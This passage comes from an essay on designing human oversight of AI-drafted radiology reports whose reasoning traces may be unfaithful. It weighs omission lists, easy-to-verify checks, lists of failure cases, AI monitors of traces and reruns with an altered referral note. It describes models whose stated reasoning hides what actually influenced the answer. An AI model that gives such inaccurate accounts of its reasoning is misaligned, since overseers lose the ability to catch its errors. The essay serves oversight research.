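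PaperTrail's list of omissions is still worth adopting because it is the only display among these designs that directly addresses missing evidence. A radiology version could list the brain regions that the draft never mentions, but it would not reveal that the referral note had influenced the draft. The list also comes from another AI process that can miss things. In two tests against existing sets of claims, PaperTrail's extraction step recovered 62% and 88% of the claims, although the lower figure may partly reflect a noisy reference set.

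### Making the check cheaper

People are more likely to check an answer if checking takes less work than doing the task themselves. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes experiments in which Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with mazes. An AI named the exit of a maze, sometimes wrongly, and online workers could accept its answer or solve the maze themselves.

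Some workers also saw an explanation. Turn-by-turn directions did not reduce over-reliance at any difficulty, because following them was as laborious as solving the maze. A coloured line showing the AI's route reduced over-reliance on hard mazes, since workers could see the line run through a wall, and it worked better still when it changed colour at the wall. On easy mazes, no explanation made a difference. A bonus for correct answers also reduced over-reliance. Workers would give up more pay for the AI's help when its explanation was simple.

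The coloured line would expose a wrong exit even if the AI had found its answer in some other way. That makes it a good template for helping overseers who can't trust a trace to show what the model did. It also works without a warning, and can have a similar effect on the decision to check. In the earlier calculation, a warning cut how bad a missed error had to be for checking to be worthwhile to about a sixth of its previous level. A tool that cut the effort of checking to about a sixth would lower that threshold by the same amount without changing anyone's beliefs.

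Most reasoning traces are closer to the turn-by-turn directions. Vasconcelos acknowledges that few existing kinds of explanation are much easier to verify than the task is to do, and suggests that developers build more.

Some answers may have no quick check. If a draft reports a bleed at the back of the brain, the software can mark the spot and the radiologist can look at it in seconds. A draft that reports no bleed, where a mistake does the most harm, has no spot to mark, so the radiologist has to read the scan to check it.

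### Telling overseers where the system fails

When overseers can't fully check every output, they need to know which ones to check most carefully. A hospital could describe the kinds of cases its tool handles badly, for example "the drafts miss more bleeds when the referral note mentions routine follow-up". Ángel Cabrera and colleagues tested such descriptions in 2023, on tasks that included spotting fake reviews. They found that the descriptions could make people working with an AI more accurate, both by helping them catch its failures and by encouraging them to rely on it where it was strong. Goyal and colleagues' list of women's colleges seemed to help in a similar way.

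Suppose that, in a hypothetical set of 1,000 drafts, 30 are wrong, and 18 of those are among the 200 drafts with such a note. Radiologists who recheck those 200 could catch up to 18 errors, compared with about six if they rechecked 200 drafts at random. A general warning can't help them choose which drafts to recheck, because it applies equally to all 1,000.

The description doesn't require anyone to interpret the model's reasoning. Someone must first find the pattern, though, by comparing old drafts with confirmed diagnoses or by rerunning the model with altered notes. They must repeat this work whenever the supplier updates the model. The remaining 800 drafts would still contain 12 errors, and radiologists might check those drafts less carefully because they aren't on the list. Nobody has measured whether descriptions of unfaithful reasoning have this side effect.

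### Changing when and how reasoning appears

The hospital could also hide both the draft and its reasoning until the radiologist has recorded a finding. The experiments on anchoring showed that this protects the first judgment more than the final one. The first judgment would be more useful if software sent every disagreement with the AI to a second reader before the radiologist saw the reasoning. The disagreement would then be reviewed even if the explanation changed the radiologist's mind. This would also counter a problem in Fogliato and colleagues' study, where radiologists who committed to a finding first were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. No known experiment has tested such a rule. Its main drawback is that a radiologist who reads every scan unaided saves little time by having a draft.

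Another option is to present opposing arguments. Warren and colleagues describe a proposal called evaluative AI, in which the system offers evidence for and against each possible conclusion and recommends none of them. In debate, a related idea, two models argue against each other. One attraction is that neither argument is presented as the model's real reason for its answer. But Palod and colleagues found only weak signs that their two-sided explanations helped. Requiring each argument to cite something visible on the scan might make the arguments more useful, though this is a guess.

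Overseers could also use reasoning to raise alarms but never to give clearance. This follows from the earlier calculation, in which a flag was far more informative than a clean trace. The rule may be hard to follow, because a person who looks for trouble in a short, tidy trace and finds none is likely to feel reassured. It would be safer for someone else to read the trace and pass on only the alarms. An AI evaluator could do this, but in *Gaming the Judge* (2026), instructing AI evaluators to distrust reasoning reduced its influence on them without eliminating it.

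Some warning signs appear only when the model runs more than once. Arcuschin and colleagues found the contradiction about the Ajay River by asking the question both ways round. They also found models that reached correct answers to hard maths problems through an illogical step, without acknowledging it, and then classified the same step as illogical when asked about it in a separate run. A separate run can therefore reveal a flaw that the original trace did not mention. Reversing a yes-or-no question would seldom catch the best models, which rarely contradicted themselves in this way. Rerunning the model on the head scan without the referral note is a more promising check because it tests a particular suspicion. Neither method can detect an influence that affects both runs equally.

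### Measuring the explanation's influence

An organisation can measure how much the AI's reasoning sways its overseers by hiding the reasoning in some cases. A hospital, for example, could have software choose at random which drafts appear with reasoning, then compare how often radiologists accept right and wrong drafts with and without it. Asking the radiologists how much the reasoning sways them would be much less reliable, because people in the anchoring experiments were poor at judging how much the anchors had influenced them.

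Wrong drafts are rare, so the hospital would need many drafts to measure the effect of showing the reasoning. Suppose radiologists accept 80% of wrong drafts when they see the reasoning and 60% when they don't. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the hospital would need about 80 wrong drafts in each group. If 3% of drafts are wrong, that means about 2,700 drafts per group. Detecting a 5-point difference, like the one in Kim and colleagues' study, would take about 1,100 wrong drafts per group, and so roughly 36,000 drafts per group. The hospital would also have to find out which drafts were wrong.

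The hospital could avoid most of this by using old scans with confirmed diagnoses, about half of them with wrong drafts. This wouldn't put any patient at risk, although radiologists who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual. If the hospital also warned a random half of the radiologists about unfaithful reasoning, it would be running the missing experiment on its own staff.

One rule in the AI Act resembles independent review. According to the European Commission, at least two competent people must separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Article 14 doesn't specify what the two people may see. If both read the same persuasive explanation, they could make the same mistake, so their agreement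 would be weaker evidence that the match is correct.

### One scan from start to finish

The designs can be combined. In the invented case below, a patient has a small bleed at the back of the brain, and the referral note says "routine follow-up".

| Step | What happens with this scan | What supports the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before using the tool, the hospital reruns it on old scans with altered notes and lists the risky cases. | "Routine follow-up" goes on the list. | Experiments on models show that such tests reveal hidden influences. Experiments on people suggest that naming the risky cases helps. |
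| 2. The radiologist reads the scan and records a finding while the draft is hidden. | The radiologist misses the bleed and records "no bleed". | Experiments on people, with mixed results. |
| 3. The software shows the AI's answer and marks any abnormality, without the reasoning. | The AI also reports no bleed, so it marks nothing. | The maze experiments, which apply only when there is something to mark. |
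| 4. An AI monitor reads the trace and passes on only alarms. | It finds none, because the trace doesn't mention the note. | Experiments show that AI systems can detect some problems in traces. The effect on overseers is an inference. |
| 5. Disagreements, alarms and listed cases go to a second radiologist, who sees only the scan. | The note is on the list. The second radiologist reports a possible bleed. | Inference. |
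| 6. The software reruns the model without the note. | The model reports a possible bleed in eight runs out of ten. | Experiments on models. The effect on overseers is an inference. |
| 7. The two radiologists compare findings, read the reasoning and check its observations against the scan. | All six observations are true, but none concerns the place where the bleed is. They overrule the draft. | Inference, with some support from the fact-checking study. |

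In this case both the radiologist and the monitor fail, and the patient depends on the list. If the hospital had never suspected the referral note, the radiologist would have signed the draft. The second radiologist's report matters more than the rerun, because the model's change of answer shows that the note influenced the draft but doesn't show which version is right.

The procedure also has a drawback, which the next table estimates for 1,000 drafts, of which 30 are wrong. The estimate assumes that a radiologist working alone disagrees with 70% of the wrong drafts and 5% of the right ones. Among the remaining drafts, the monitor raises an alarm on 40% of the wrong ones and 2% of the right ones. As before, the list contains 200 drafts, including 18 of the wrong ones.

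| What triggers a second reading | Second readings | Wrong drafts among them | Wrong drafts signed without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 70 | 21 | 9 |
| Disagreement or an alarm | 92 | 25 | 5 |
| Disagreement, an alarm or the list | 264 | 28 | 2 |

Adding the list sends about 170 more drafts for a second reading, of which three are wrong, or roughly one in 50. The extra reading time may be justified for brain bleeds but not for sprained ankles.

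This estimate is probably optimistic. It assumes that the monitor catches the errors the radiologist misses as often as it catches others, but the model may also miss a bleed too faint for the radiologist to notice, leaving nothing suspicious in the trace. If the monitor caught only 10% of the errors the radiologist misses, its alarms would send about 19 more drafts for a second reading, of which about one would be wrong. The second radiologist will also miss some bleeds.

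A hospital that can't afford an unaided first reading of every scan could reserve it for listed cases and a random sample of the rest. It would catch fewer errors, but it could estimate from the sample how many it was missing.

### The case for showing reasoning

The hospital would lose something useful if it removed the AI's reasoning altogether, even though that reasoning can mislead overseers and a clean trace is weak evidence. In most of the experiments without warnings, seeing reasons made people more willing to accept right answers, and often raised acceptance of right answers more than wrong ones. Arcuschin and colleagues, who documented unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts, still consider reasoning useful for assessing outputs, as long as nobody treats it as a complete account of how the model produced them.

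Seeing an AI's reasoning also gives people a chance to catch its mistakes. One of Warren and colleagues' participants reported that "by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic", and others noticed explanations that didn't match the documents. Participants made the appropriate choice about 68% to 70% of the time in all three groups, but those with explanations opened fewer documents, which matters for an overseer with a long queue.

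The case for showing reasoning is strongest for a proof or calculation that the reader can check line by line, and weakest for a judgment that weighs evidence, such as whether a head scan is clean. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* concludes that no single form of explanation suffices for every task.

Showing the reasoning after the radiologists have recorded their own findings, as in the procedure above, keeps much of its value, because they can still use the six lines as a list of things to look for. The screen could label the lines "points in favour of this answer" instead of "how the AI reached this answer". Nobody seems to have tested whether that wording changes how people use them, but it would at least remove a claim that the software's developers can't support.

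A hospital that hides the model's reasoning from its radiologists should still keep a record of it. When a draft turns out to be wrong, the record may mention the note, measurement or earlier report that caused the error, and the hospital can then add similar cases to its list.
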